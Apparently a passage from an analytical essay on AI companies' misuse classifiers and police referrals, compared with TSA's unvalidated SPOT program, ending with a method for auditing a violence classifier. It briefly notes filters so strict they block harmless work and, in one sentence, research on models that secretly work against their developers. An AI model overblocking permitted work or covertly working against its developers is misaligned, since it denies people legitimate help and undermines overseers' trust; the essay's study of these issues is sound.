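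OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described what happened in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether it had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account, but OpenAI did not contact the police because the reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning."

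Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's critical piece based on press reports, says that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. 1News (2026) reports that OpenAI's threshold for contacting police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The company also argued that reporting users too often could distress young people if officers showed up unannounced.

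The automated part of the system correctly flagged the account of someone who later killed eight people. A more accurate classifier would not have changed the outcome, because people made the decision that mattered. The ban also failed to keep her off ChatGPT. After the attack, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account and shared that account with the police.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would report the banned account if it discovered the account today. This is weak evidence that the new criteria are better, because OpenAI already knew what the user had gone on to do, and it is easy to write criteria that cover one known attacker. It is harder to tell how many harmless users OpenAI would report under the same criteria, and it has not published an estimate.

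O'Leary said that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago," which would have been before the shooting. She did not say when the new criteria took effect. If they were in use before February 10, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had recently banned and might have reported this one in time. A company that lowers its threshold should recheck cases that fell just below the old one.

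Nobody knows whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the attack in February 2026. The police might have gotten her help or removed any weapons they found, or they might have found no grounds to act. The province's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the shooting. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized in April for not alerting the police, and Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient."

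OpenAI's public wording has changed too. In August 2025, OpenAI said it "may refer" a case involving an imminent threat of serious physical harm. Its April 2026 statement says that it notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk of harm, without the words "serious physical." This could just be looser writing, but users can't tell from it whether OpenAI would now report threats such as a plan to stalk someone.

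### Police reports in 2026

One case that began with an OpenAI report ended in a guilty plea. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, by the South Korean journalist 박 (2026), describes a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida who told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had recorded her hobbies and the places she went. He planned to wait for her in the parking lot of a sports facility, shoot her if she rejected him, and then kill himself.

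OpenAI reviewed the conversations and told the FBI, which passed the information to investigators in Florida. The man was jailed until he posted $100,000 bail, and he lost his job. After he pleaded guilty, a court ordered eight years of probation and two years of electronic monitoring. He had told ChatGPT he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer said he owned no guns.

This is about as strong as evidence from a chat gets, with a particular victim, place, method and deadline. It would probably have met OpenAI's old threshold. The plea doesn't prove that he would have carried out the plan, but few people would want the company to wait to see whether he did.

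Anthropic also reported a user in Florida. According to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026), the company's software flagged a woman's conversations about shooting up a sheriff's office. An employee reviewed them, and Anthropic judged the threat credible and informed the local police. Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat of violence, a felony. The sheriff said she had admitted using Claude like a "diary."

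Such a charge doesn't prove that the flag was right about her intentions, because the alleged crime is the threat itself. A conviction would mostly confirm what Anthropic had already read.

These cases also can't show how a typical report turns out, because journalists are much more likely to hear about an arrest than about an officer who visits someone, finds nothing wrong and leaves.

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but published no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell whether its relaxed criteria led to more of them. Its first Community Safety Report, planned for early 2027, will cover only the second half of 2026, so readers still won't be able to compare referrals before and after the change unless OpenAI adds older figures. Even with those figures, a rise might come from having more users.

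Governments also get information by asking for it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, and another 28 emergency requests. The page does not give the purpose of each request. But if the legal process allows it, conversations that a company keeps to catch misuse can also be used in other investigations.

### Notices to parents

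OpenAI's alerts to parents first covered signs of distress. If its system and human reviewers detect a possible crisis, the company may notify a parent, but it shares only what the parent needs to keep the teenager safe. *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026) reports that the alerts were extended in July to cover teenagers banned over violence. In August, NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) said that alerts about eating disorders would follow within weeks. OpenAI is also working on alerts to parents when it pauses a teenager's account for repeatedly discussing violence.

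Telling a parent is a sensible step between closing an account and calling the police. Parents can lock up a gun, find a therapist or ask their child what is going on. They also know things a reviewer cannot see in a chat, such as whether the child has been writing a war novel.

But a notice can also do harm. A parent who learns that OpenAI banned their son over violence but hasn't seen the conversation may assume the worst. Some teenagers write about violence because they are afraid of someone at home, and a notice could put them in more danger.

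Each new kind of alert also needs its own test. A classifier that is good at recognizing suicidal messages may be poor at recognizing eating disorders. For example, it could mistake an athlete's calorie counts or a student's health essay for signs of one. Parents therefore can't judge how much to trust an alert about food from the classifier's accuracy on suicide risk.

The protections for teenagers rely on another prediction, the user's age. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, anyone the system estimates to be under 18 automatically gets the teen version. Adults can prove their age to leave it, but Bot Mutiny found no figures in OpenAI's October announcement on how many adults are wrongly placed in it.

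### Legal duties to report

US federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse once they know about it. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, about 300 times the rate of its police referrals in the third quarter. This duty is comparatively easy to apply because possessing or sharing the material is itself a crime, and a reviewer can usually recognize it without predicting what the user will do next.

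A duty to report planned violence would be much harder to apply. The European Union has a version of this duty in Article 18 of its Digital Services Act, which requires services that host users' content to notify the authorities if they learn of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Whether this covers private conversations with a chatbot depends on whether the chatbot counts as a hosting service, which is open to dispute. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canadian officials warned OpenAI that they would turn to regulation if the company did not change its practices.

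A legal duty would have advantages. It could set one threshold for every company, which lawmakers would have to defend in public. It would also stop a company from keeping quiet about a dangerous user to avoid bad publicity.

A law that punishes companies for missed reports but not for needless ones could lead them to report almost everything, because their safest policy would be to send the police every doubtful case. The 13-year-old's arrest in Tennessee followed a report under a similar rule for schools. A better law would require a human review before each report and make companies publish how many reports they send and what comes of them.

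### How low should the threshold be?

Tumbler Ridge is a strong argument for reporting more users. A lower threshold for reporting might have prevented eight deaths, and even an unpleasant visit from the police is a small harm by comparison. The police may also know things the company doesn't, such as whether the user owns a gun or has threatened someone before.

The argument against reporting people to the police is that published tests measure whether classifiers recognize forbidden content, but not whether they predict violence. Frequent reports might also discourage people who have violent thoughts from telling anyone, including a chatbot that might have encouraged them to get help.

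To see what lowering the threshold involves, suppose reviewers look at 1,000 accounts with serious violent content in a year, and five of the users later attack someone.

| What the company reports | Users reported | Future attackers reported | Harmless users reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only specific, imminent plans | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Any credible risk, even without a stated plan | 200 | 4 | 196 |
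| All serious violent content | 1,000 | 5 | 995 |

Moving from the first threshold to the second finds two more attackers and reports 178 more harmless people, or 89 for each extra attacker. Moving from the second to the third finds one more attacker but reports 799 more harmless people. The expected-cost rule should therefore apply to the reports a change would add, not to the average report.

Many people would accept 89 unnecessary visits for a good chance of stopping a school shooting if the visits were calm conversations, but they might refuse if armed officers broke down the door each time. A company can't control how the police respond, but its report can state what it knows and doesn't know, and include the messages that make a threat look less serious as well as those that make it look worse.

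The real figures for this table have never been published, so nobody can say exactly where the threshold should be. OpenAI's decision to consider reporting users who have not stated all three of a target, a method and a date is still reasonable, because attackers may not describe their full plans to ChatGPT, and Tumbler Ridge showed how much a strict test could miss. But the decision to report someone should rest on a careful human review of the whole case, since there is no good evidence for reporting people on a classifier's score alone.

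Public pressure may make it hard to keep that balance. The public hears about an attacker whom a company failed to report, and the victims' families can sue. A harmless person who gets a visit from the police may never find out which company reported them.

### Open decisions and drift

Expanding a monitoring program can be right, since a company that discovers a new danger should respond to it. But someone with the authority to approve the new use should decide on it, explain it publicly and check whether it works, rather than letting it grow out of what staff happen to be doing.

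The visa checks at Newark were a case of drift, in which one manager changed whom the officers looked for, against the program's own practice. Sending officers on patrols outside airports was an official decision, but TSA did not measure what they achieved there. Political use of Quiet Skies, if the allegations are true, would be worse than either, because officials would have hidden the new purpose.

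OpenAI publicly announced and explained its July and October changes, which is much better than letting the program drift. It was less open about relaxing its criteria for reports to police. O'Leary described that change in detail only after the shooting, and OpenAI still hasn't published the full criteria. Openness also doesn't make a method accurate, as with SPOT, which TSA deployed openly.

Stored data makes it easier for a program to expand beyond its first purpose, because staff can find new uses for the data without collecting more. Under Anthropic's seven-year limit, a classifier score produced in 2026 to decide whether to block an answer could still be on file in 2033, when someone may want to use it to judge whether the user is dangerous.

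## Why do institutions keep methods they have not validated?

TSA kept SPOT as a separate program for about seven years after GAO first reported that nobody had validated it. The program had cost at least $1.5 billion by the end of 2015, according to the ACLU. TSA and DHS answered most criticisms, and some of their answers would sound reasonable coming from an AI company.

### How a feasibility trial became a national program

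TSA began its trial of SPOT at Boston's Logan airport in 2003. The airport's security director told GAO that the main purpose was to understand the program's potential, not to validate it. In October 2004, TSA extended the trial to Providence, Rhode Island, and Portland, Maine. TSA judged the trial a success because the airports had found it easy to train staff and fit the program into their security work.

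TSA also pointed to what officers had found. In Providence, they picked out two people carrying illegal drugs, and police arrested a third person over a fraudulent passport. In Portland, they found a passenger with several passports and a hidden luggage compartment. Police interviewed and released the passenger.

A trial like this can reveal practical problems, but TSA could not learn whether officers chose better than chance without also searching some passengers at random. Instead, it added two more trial airports in October 2005 and nine more that December, as part of its holiday preparations. Senior officials told GAO that they had not analyzed the trials because the program was so new and they were concentrating on expanding it to more airports.

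| Fiscal year | Behavior detection officers | Evidence that SPOT worked |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 589 | None beyond the feasibility trials |
| 2008 | 2,011 | The same, with a validation study under way |
| 2010 | 2,986 | The same, and GAO had reported the gap |
| 2012 | About 3,000 | The 2011 study, which GAO later judged inconclusive |
| 2017 | About 2,660, whom TSA moved to other screening work | Valid research for 8 of 36 indicators |

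TSA said it started SPOT without waiting for validation because it needed to address threats that its other security measures might miss. That was a fair reason to start, especially since TSA knew of no validated program to copy, but a weaker reason to add about 2,400 officers over the next three years. TSA could have compared SPOT with random searches at the first 42 airports before sending officers to another 119.

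DHS rules also made it easier to deploy people than machines. The department required major equipment purchases to pass tests in operating conditions before deployment. GAO noted that SPOT would probably cost more than $1 billion over its lifetime, enough to put a purchase under the department's strictest review. But SPOT was not a purchase, so the rules did not apply. DHS guidance recommended a cost-benefit analysis before any new program, but TSA deployed SPOT without one.

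SPOT did not have its own line in the budget. TSA paid for it from three broader accounts, which may have made it harder for Congress to notice how fast the program was growing.

### What happened after the audits

An agency can carry out almost all of an audit's recommendations without establishing whether its method works. By October 2013, TSA had carried out 10 of the 11 recommendations from GAO's 2010 audit, which included improving its data entry rules and writing a plan for measuring performance. It still could not show that SPOT worked.

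GAO's 2013 recommendation was harder to satisfy because it called for TSA to limit funding until the agency had valid evidence. DHS refused and wanted to keep spending at the current level while TSA shortened the list of indicators and tested the new procedures. DHS expected to have enough results by the end of 2014.

Congress responded in the 2015 appropriations act, passed that March. According to GAO, the act withheld $25 million from TSA's headquarters until the agency reported evidence that behavioral indicators could identify dangerous passengers, along with its plans for collecting more data. The report TSA submitted in August 2015 discussed the research behind the revised indicators and described several tests, only one of which had begun.

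This pressure was mild, because the $25 million was about a third of 1 percent of TSA's aviation security funding that year and did not come out of the behavior detection officers' pay. The condition also depended on a report that TSA wrote itself, which made it much easier to satisfy than an independent test with a minimum result would have been. Two years later, GAO found that TSA still had no valid evidence for most of the revised indicators.

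Washington Examiner's *Watchdog* (2017) reports that TSA shrank the program after the 2013 audit, from about 3,100 officers to 2,600, which reduced annual costs by about $35.4 million. TSA officials told GAO that the audit's recommendation was one of several reasons for the cuts.

In fiscal year 2017, which began in October 2016, TSA ended the separate program and moved the remaining officers, with $196 million in funding, into ordinary checkpoint screening. Passenger numbers were rising and the checkpoints needed staff, which probably made the decision easier because TSA could close the program without laying off its officers.

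Behavior detection itself continued in a narrower form. In August 2017, TSA began training ordinary screeners to use the 36 revised indicators alongside other duties, such as checking documents. It called this method Optimized Behavior Detection. By January 2019, TSA had trained 2,541 of its roughly 43,000 screeners, at 117 airports, according to HSToday.

That is nearly as many people as had held the old job, but they made only 506 referrals in 2018, about one for every five trained screeners. In 2022, GAO was still reporting on supervisors' checks of behavior detection, so the method outlasted the program by several years. The 2019 count is too old to show how many screeners use the method in 2026.

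GAO eventually closed its funding recommendation as implemented because TSA had cut the spending. It added that TSA should keep limiting this spending until it had valid evidence.

### Counting referrals and arrests

The audits document most of the practices that could have helped SPOT survive. We can only infer how much each one helped, because we can't observe what would have happened to the program without it.

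One reason TSA kept an unvalidated screening method was that the agency measured activity instead of results. Its 2012 plan listed 40 measures it would ideally collect, and by June 2013 it had some information on 18. TSA expected to need at least three more years before it could report on effectiveness. In the meantime, it tracked police calls and arrests, which can rise simply because officers search more people.

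Counting referrals can also change how officers behave. TSA's investigators at Newark found that many officers believed making more referrals led to promotion. GAO's analysis gives that belief a little support, because officers with higher performance scores made more referrals even after GAO adjusted for their airport and other characteristics. But the scores explained at most about 1 percent of the variation in referrals, and attentive officers might both score better and notice more.

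The ACLU found internal investigation files that describe officers "assigning behaviors where no such behavior existed." The files show that some officers inflated their reports, though not that they did it to get promoted.

TSA's 2012 plan warned managers against collecting individual officers' referral rates, because officers might take the rates as a measure of performance and refer more people.

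### A cost-benefit analysis that assumed success

In December 2012, TSA completed the cost-benefit analysis of SPOT that GAO had recommended two years earlier. It concluded that the officers were an integral part of checkpoint screening. GAO found that the analysis took its evidence of the officers' effectiveness from the flawed 2011 study. The analysis also assumed that each year the country faced a loss on the scale of the September 11 attacks, which TSA put at $50 billion.

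A simplified version shows how much the second assumption matters. Let C be the program's annual cost, L the loss from one attack, and r the number of attacks per year that would succeed without the program. The program pays for itself if the share of those attacks it prevents is at least:

C / (r × L)

The table uses an annual cost of $200 million and TSA's $50 billion loss.

| How often such an attack would succeed without SPOT | Share SPOT must prevent to break even |
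|---|---|
| Every year | 0.4% |
| Every 10 years | 4% |
| Every 50 years | 20% |
| Every 250 years | 100% |

If there were one attack a year, officers would need to stop only one in 250 for the program to pass this test. A program that did nothing would pass if its managers assumed that it worked 1 percent of the time.

TSA officials said they chose the figures to match the agency's wider risk assessment. But only four of the 12 leading aviation attack scenarios in that assessment were on the scale of September 11, and the cost analysis left out smaller attacks without explanation. Including them would probably have raised the share of attacks that SPOT had to prevent.

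TSA also assumed that an officer could meaningfully assess 450 passengers an hour, or one every eight seconds. In 2010, it had told GAO that officers had about 30 seconds per passenger. The two figures are compatible if an officer can assess several people at once, but TSA had no data on whether officers could do that or how soon they got tired.

### The argument that every layer matters

Another reason DHS gave for refusing to limit SPOT's funding was that TSA's security measures were "interrelated parts," so disrupting one might weaken the others. TSA counted 20 layers of security, from intelligence gathering to locked cockpit doors. It had told GAO in 2010 that each layer could stop an attack by itself and that combining them multiplied their value.

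An imperfect layer of security can still be worth keeping. If two layers each stop half of all attackers and fail independently, together they stop three-quarters. But if one layer stops nobody, removing it leaves the other just as effective and frees money to improve it. The argument for layering therefore works only if each layer contributes something, and TSA had not shown that SPOT did.

GAO replied that TSA had no measures for comparing behavior detection with other kinds of screening. It also pointed out that TSA did not use every method at every airport and had stopped using some equipment it found unneeded or ineffective, so TSA was evidently able to remove a layer of screening.

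Four years later, in 2017, GAO reported that TSA still had no effectiveness data for behavior detection, and none for its air marshals, who cost about $800 million a year. TSA had a tool for comparing some layers of security but none that weighed cost and effectiveness across all of them. Officials said such a comparison was difficult because the security system kept changing.

TSA had no data on how much any of its security layers, including SPOT, deterred attacks. Some attackers may well have stayed away from airports with behavior detection officers, and arrest figures would not show this. A supporter could therefore argue that deterrence was SPOT's main value, but without data, someone could make the same argument for any program. GAO recommended that TSA look for ways to measure deterrence, and DHS agreed.

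### What secrecy kept from the experts

After GAO recommended an independent review of the validation study, DHS assembled 12 researchers and law enforcement professionals, who met for one day in February 2011. For security reasons, TSA did not let them see the indicators, the score sheet, the study's data or the full final report. TSA believed the panel's job was to evaluate the study's methods, which did not require seeing the score sheet. Several members said the restrictions made their task harder.

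Two years later, DHS cited the support of this panel of experts, who had not been able to check the evidence. With access to the data, they might have found the negative relationships between indicators and outcomes that GAO later reported.

TSA had a real reason for secrecy, since an attacker who knew the checklist could try to avoid the behaviors on it. But TSA could address this by choosing reviewers who can keep a secret, as GAO's auditors did. The ACLU also accuses TSA of overstating the science to Congress and auditors, or of not disclosing material that undermined it. This is an opponent's reading of TSA's files, and the case against secrecy doesn't depend on it.

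### Who gets blamed for a mistake?

Officials may also have kept SPOT because they expected more blame for missing an attacker than for stopping a harmless passenger. If TSA had ended the program and an attack had followed, Congress would have asked who made that decision. A harmless passenger who was stopped would usually lose 13 minutes and might never learn why.

This explanation is plausible, but it is an inference, because GAO did not study officials' fear of blame. In its letter, DHS stressed the continuing terrorist threat and the danger of cutting funds, and it did not count the time harmless passengers lost as a drawback. That is consistent with fear of blame, but an official who sincerely believed that SPOT worked would have written much the same letter.

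### The Department of Energy's polygraph decision

After the National Research Council concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate for agencies to rely on in employee screening, the Department of Energy at first responded much as TSA had. In April 2003, it proposed keeping its polygraph program essentially unchanged, arguing that doubts about the test's accuracy were not enough reason to abandon it.

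By September the department had changed its position. Deputy Secretary Kyle McSlarrow told a Senate committee that it planned to cut the positions subject to mandatory screening from about 20,000 to about 4,500. In 2006, the department issued a final rule that ended routine polygraph screening of applicants and employees when there was no specific cause for it.

Several things may explain why the department gave up more readily than TSA. Congress had already told it to write new rules with the scientific review in mind, so it had to defend its choice publicly. It also tested nuclear weapons scientists, many of whom had objected to the tests. They could judge the evidence for themselves, and the department did not want to lose them. Airline passengers had no comparable influence over TSA.

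These explanations are inferences too. But the scientific evidence alone cannot explain the decision, because the CIA and other intelligence agencies had access to the same review and kept using polygraphs for screening.

### Do AI companies face the same pressures?

AI companies have their own reasons to fear a missed threat more than a false alarm. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI's chief executive apologized for not calling the police, and Canadian officials threatened regulation. Companies can also be sued. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Their complaint alleged that the company's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but not ended the conversations.

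Lawsuits like this can push a company to take its flags seriously, but they could also discourage it from testing its classifiers. A good test produces a written record of the dangerous conversations a classifier missed, and a lawyer might later use that record to argue that the company knew about the problem. There is no direct evidence that any company has avoided a test for this reason, but an auditor should consider the possibility.

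Safety policies add another pressure when they allow a company to release a model only if its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with additional protections, including classifiers, because it could not rule out that its policy on weapons risks required them. Such policies give a company a strong reason to build filters before a release, a reason TSA did not have when it deployed SPOT.

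But they also make a valuable product depend on the filter being judged effective. Staff may be tempted to accept weak evidence that it works, much as TSA did in its cost analysis, or they may make the filter so strict that it blocks a lot of harmless work. Anthropic openly chose something like the second option when it released Claude Fable 5 with very strict biology safeguards instead of delaying general access.

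Competition for staff may encourage visible safety measures more than tested ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Other companies, he writes, then become much more interested in that practice. Good ideas could plausibly spread this way, but a recruit can find out whether a company has a misuse classifier much more easily than whether it works.

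AI companies also keep enforcement details secret, for much the same reason as TSA. If OpenAI published its exact thresholds, some users would stay just below them. The companies could still show the details to outsiders who agree to keep them confidential. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who are supposed to have access similar to an employee's. That would be a large improvement on what DHS's panel got in 2011, if the evaluators can examine the misuse classifiers and publish their conclusions.

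### Pressure from customers

AI companies have a reason to reduce false alarms because they can lose paying customers. TSA never had this reason, since a passenger whom SPOT officers wrongly stopped could not choose a different security agency. A programmer whose request Claude refuses can often switch to another company's model in seconds, and may also complain publicly.

Classifiers are also easier to change than a workforce. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and announced a retrained biology classifier in August. TSA took almost four years after the 2013 audit to begin training screeners on its revised indicators. A company can replace a classifier without finding new jobs for thousands of people, so it has less reason to defend the old one.

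These advantages make it unlikely that an AI company would keep a filter as unproductive as SPOT for a decade if the filter annoyed many customers. But customers mostly press a company to fix the mistakes they notice, such as blocked answers, and they don't notice when the filter misses an attacker. A company can therefore satisfy them by making the filter more lenient, without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

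Customers put the least pressure on companies to fix the mistakes that do the most harm. A large business can threaten to cancel its contract if the company keeps blocking answers it needs. But a person whom the company wrongly reports to the police may be one of hundreds of millions of users, and losing that subscription costs the company almost nothing.

### Anthropic's November 2026 pause

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would hold back the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the aim as ensuring that safety and security measures keep up with development. Anthropic also delayed its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress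 by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

Anthropic's pause is good evidence that an AI company can admit that its filters are inadequate and slow down because of it. TSA, by contrast, added officers to SPOT while it waited for the validation study. The pause also shows that a company won't always declare a filter good enough just because a release depends on it.

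It is less clear how much the pause cost Anthropic. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and a delayed product presumably means delayed sales. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news and that the company was facing growing criticism from people concerned about AI safety. Share prices move for many reasons, but if investors and critics both welcomed the pause, we can infer little from it about what Anthropic would do when caution was unpopular.

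The decision to pause also doesn't establish that Anthropic gives false alarms enough weight, since a company that cared only about missed threats would have good reason to make the same choice. We can't tell from the pause how often the filters are wrong, or whether the company has tested them well enough to know.

When Anthropic resumes general releases, outsiders will be able to judge whether the filters improved if it publishes the error rates it required and the results that met them. If it says only that it is satisfied, they will have to take its word, as Congress largely had to take TSA's in 2015.

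## What would an audit of a misuse classifier have to measure?

Suppose a company asks an outside auditor to test a classifier meant to detect users planning violence. In three months, the classifier screens a billion conversations and flags 100,000. The company's staff review the flags, ban some users and report a few to the police. The auditor has to measure how often the flags are correct and how many plans the classifier misses.

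### Choosing the claim before seeing the results

To be testable, a claim about a classifier has to be more specific than "our classifier keeps people safe." A company could claim, for example, that its classifier flags at least 80 percent of conversations in which a user describes a real plan to injure someone, and that at least 20 percent of its flags are right. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a similar approach, in which outside evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims. Apollo, which tests AI models, was concerned with models that secretly work against their developers, but the approach also suits classifiers.

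Reviewers also need a definition of a "real plan" that they can apply to a transcript. It might require a target and a stated intention, and exclude fiction, history and angry outbursts. If the company chose the definition after seeing the results, it could be tempted to count outbursts as plans. Suppose 600 of 2,000 flagged conversations contain plans and another 500 contain only outbursts. Counting the outbursts would raise precision from 30 to 55 percent without any change to the classifier.

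This definition covers what people write, so the audit can't show whether flagged users go on to attack anyone. That would take a separate study using police or court records, and attacks are so rare that it might need years of data.

The company should give the auditor its definition, its pass marks and the exact version of the classifier before anyone draws a sample.

### Mixing flagged and random conversations

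The auditor picks 2,000 flagged conversations and 30,000 unflagged ones at random, shuffles them, and doesn't tell reviewers which ones were flagged. In DHS's 2011 study of SPOT, officers knew how each passenger had been picked. According to GAO, the contractor used the same officers for both groups partly to maintain normal security coverage. An AI company doesn't have this constraint, because a second team can review stored conversations later.

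Deleting the classifier's score isn't enough to hide its decision from reviewers, because a blocked answer may leave a refusal or warning at the end of the transcript. The auditor can remove these messages and cut unflagged conversations off at similar points. Reviewers may also start to skim because so few of the conversations are flagged, so the auditor should include some conversations known to contain harmful plans to check that reviewers are paying attention.

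Both groups then need to go through the same later stages. The company would bias the test if it searched flagged users' entire histories but read only one conversation from each unflagged user. Suppose an alarming message appears in 2 percent of users' histories but only 0.1 percent of single conversations. Random flags would then look 20 times better than chance. Reviewers should get the same amount of account history, and the same time to read it, in every case.

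If a reviewer finds an imminent threat in a conversation that the classifier missed, the reviewer should record a judgment and then immediately pass the case to the company's usual team. The audit can then still use the judgment, and nobody has to ignore a danger for the audit.

Suppose the reviewers find plans in 600 of the 2,000 flagged conversations. Precision is 30 percent, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, so the classifier passes the 20 percent mark, even though about 70,000 of its 100,000 flags are wrong.

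### Checking the reviewers and the distribution of errors

These figures depend on how well reviewers recognize a plan. At least two people should judge each conversation separately, and the auditor should report how often they agreed before they discussed it.

Simple agreement can be misleading when most cases are harmless. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 conversations and each finds 100 plans, but only 50 are in the same conversations. They agree on 900 of the 1,000, which sounds excellent. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would happen by chance. If A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance, then:

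kappa = (A − E) / (1 − E)

Two people who each marked 10 percent of conversations at random would agree 82 percent of the time, so kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If a plan counts only when both reviewers see it, 5 percent of the conversations contain one, but the share is three times as high, 15 percent, if either reviewer's vote is enough.

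The auditor should also find out who gets the 70,000 wrong flags. They could fall on 70,000 people once each or on 5,000 people 14 times each, and the second pattern is much worse if repeated flags lead to a ban. A random sample will include few flags from small language groups, so the auditor should draw extra flags for each major language. The company needs to keep records for this from the start, which GAO found TSA had not done.

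### How many cases did the classifier miss?

Missed plans are the hardest to count because they are scattered among nearly a billion conversations that nobody had a reason to read. Suppose the reviewers find no plans at all in the 30,000 unflagged conversations. If a share *p* of unflagged conversations contains a plan, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent, which is roughly 3/*n*. For 30,000 conversations, it is 1 in 10,000, which allows for up to 100,000 missed plans in a billion conversations. Since the classifier correctly flagged about 30,000 plans, its sensitivity could be anywhere from about 23 percent to 100 percent.

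To support the company's claim of 80 percent, reviewers would have to read about 400,000 unflagged conversations and find no misuse. At five minutes each, this would take about 33,000 hours, or a year's work for 17 or 18 people.

Reviewers' mistakes make the result even less certain. If they miss half the plans they read, the upper bound doubles. If they wrongly see a plan in one of every 10,000 harmless conversations, they will report about three plans in the sample even if it contains none.

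### Sampling near the threshold

The auditor can find missed cases more efficiently by using the classifier's scores, because a conversation that almost triggered a flag is more likely to contain a plan than one that scored close to zero. The next table shows what might happen if reviewers still read 30,000 unflagged conversations but took 10,000 from each of three score ranges.

| Score | Conversations | Plans found in 10,000 | Estimated plans missed | 95% upper bound |
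|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 1 million | 100 | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Middle | 99 million | 0 | 0 | 30,000 |
| Low | 900 million | 0 | 0 | 270,000 |

This sample shows that the classifier missed about 10,000 plans just below the threshold. A purely random sample of 30,000 would most likely have included none of them. Since the classifier caught 30,000 plans and missed at least about 10,000, its sensitivity is no higher than about 75 percent, and the company's claim of 80 percent is almost certainly false.

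But the auditor now knows less about the low-scoring conversations, which could include up to 270,000 plans. Each one that reviewers read represents 90,000 others, so a single plan found there would raise the estimate by 90,000, even if it was really a short story that the reviewer had misread.

Other sources can help reveal dangerous plans that the classifier scored low. Users may report each other, investigators may discover a dangerous account in some other way, and a company can check how its classifier scored someone who later attacked people. If the classifier flagged 60 of 100 plans found through such sources, that suggests a sensitivity of about 60 percent for plans of that kind. This estimate leaves out plans that no source detects.

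### Planting test cases

The auditor can also open test accounts and follow scripts about planning an attack. The auditor knows which accounts are tests and can easily count the ones the classifier misses. TSA planned a similar test, in which actors would go through airport screening, but never used it.

Planted cases can test the human stages too. The company's ordinary reviewers shouldn't know which accounts are tests, but someone senior has to stop any report about a test account before it reaches the police.

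If the classifier flagged 180 of 200 planted conversations, its measured sensitivity would be 90 percent. In this example, its sensitivity to real plans can't be that high, so the scripts must have been easier to recognize than real plans. A real attacker may be vaguer than a scriptwriter or spread a plan over months. Planted cases also can't show how common real plans are.

Outsiders can run such tests without a company's help. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to a parent's account, and that no alerts arrived.

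This is strong evidence of a problem, because an alert system that worked only a quarter of the time would have about a 3 percent chance of failing all 12 independent tests. But the accounts were all new, and OpenAI may detect a crisis more easily when an account has a longer history. OpenAI had also announced its eating disorder alerts only in August, so they may not have been running yet. The testers could not measure how often parents get false alarms, because that would require OpenAI's records.

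### New uses and a deadline

A classifier's test result applies only to the use that was tested. The company should keep a log of every change, with the date, the reason and the person who approved it. The next table gives a test for each kind of change.

| Change | Test before it takes effect |
|---|---|
| Retrained classifier, same use | A hidden set of old cases and a fresh sample of flags |
| New product or language | Fresh samples of flagged and unflagged conversations from it |
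| New kind of misuse | A full audit with a new definition |
| Harsher response to a flag | A check that precision is high enough for that response |

The last row matters even if the classifier stays the same. Under the invented harm figures used earlier for different responses, 30 percent precision would justify a ban but not a police report.

The company also needs a date by which the classifier must meet its pass marks, and a consequence if it doesn't. SPOT continued past DHS's own target date for showing results. The company in the example might have six months to retrain its classifier and reach 80 percent sensitivity.

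Switching off an imperfect safeguard may be worse than keeping it. The company could instead keep using the classifier to block answers or send cases to a reviewer, but stop banning or reporting people because of its flags unless other evidence supports the decision. If managers want an extension, they should have to explain why publicly and set a new date.

### Comparing the plan with the 2008 framework

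The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) contains a framework for judging government programs that use personal data to look for terrorists. It recommends that agencies state a program's purpose, try it at a few sites before expanding it, and reassess it whenever they put it to a new use. Testing should be blind where possible, no agency or vendor should do all the testing of its own system, and an independent party should audit compliance at least once a year. A program could be canceled after a poor review.

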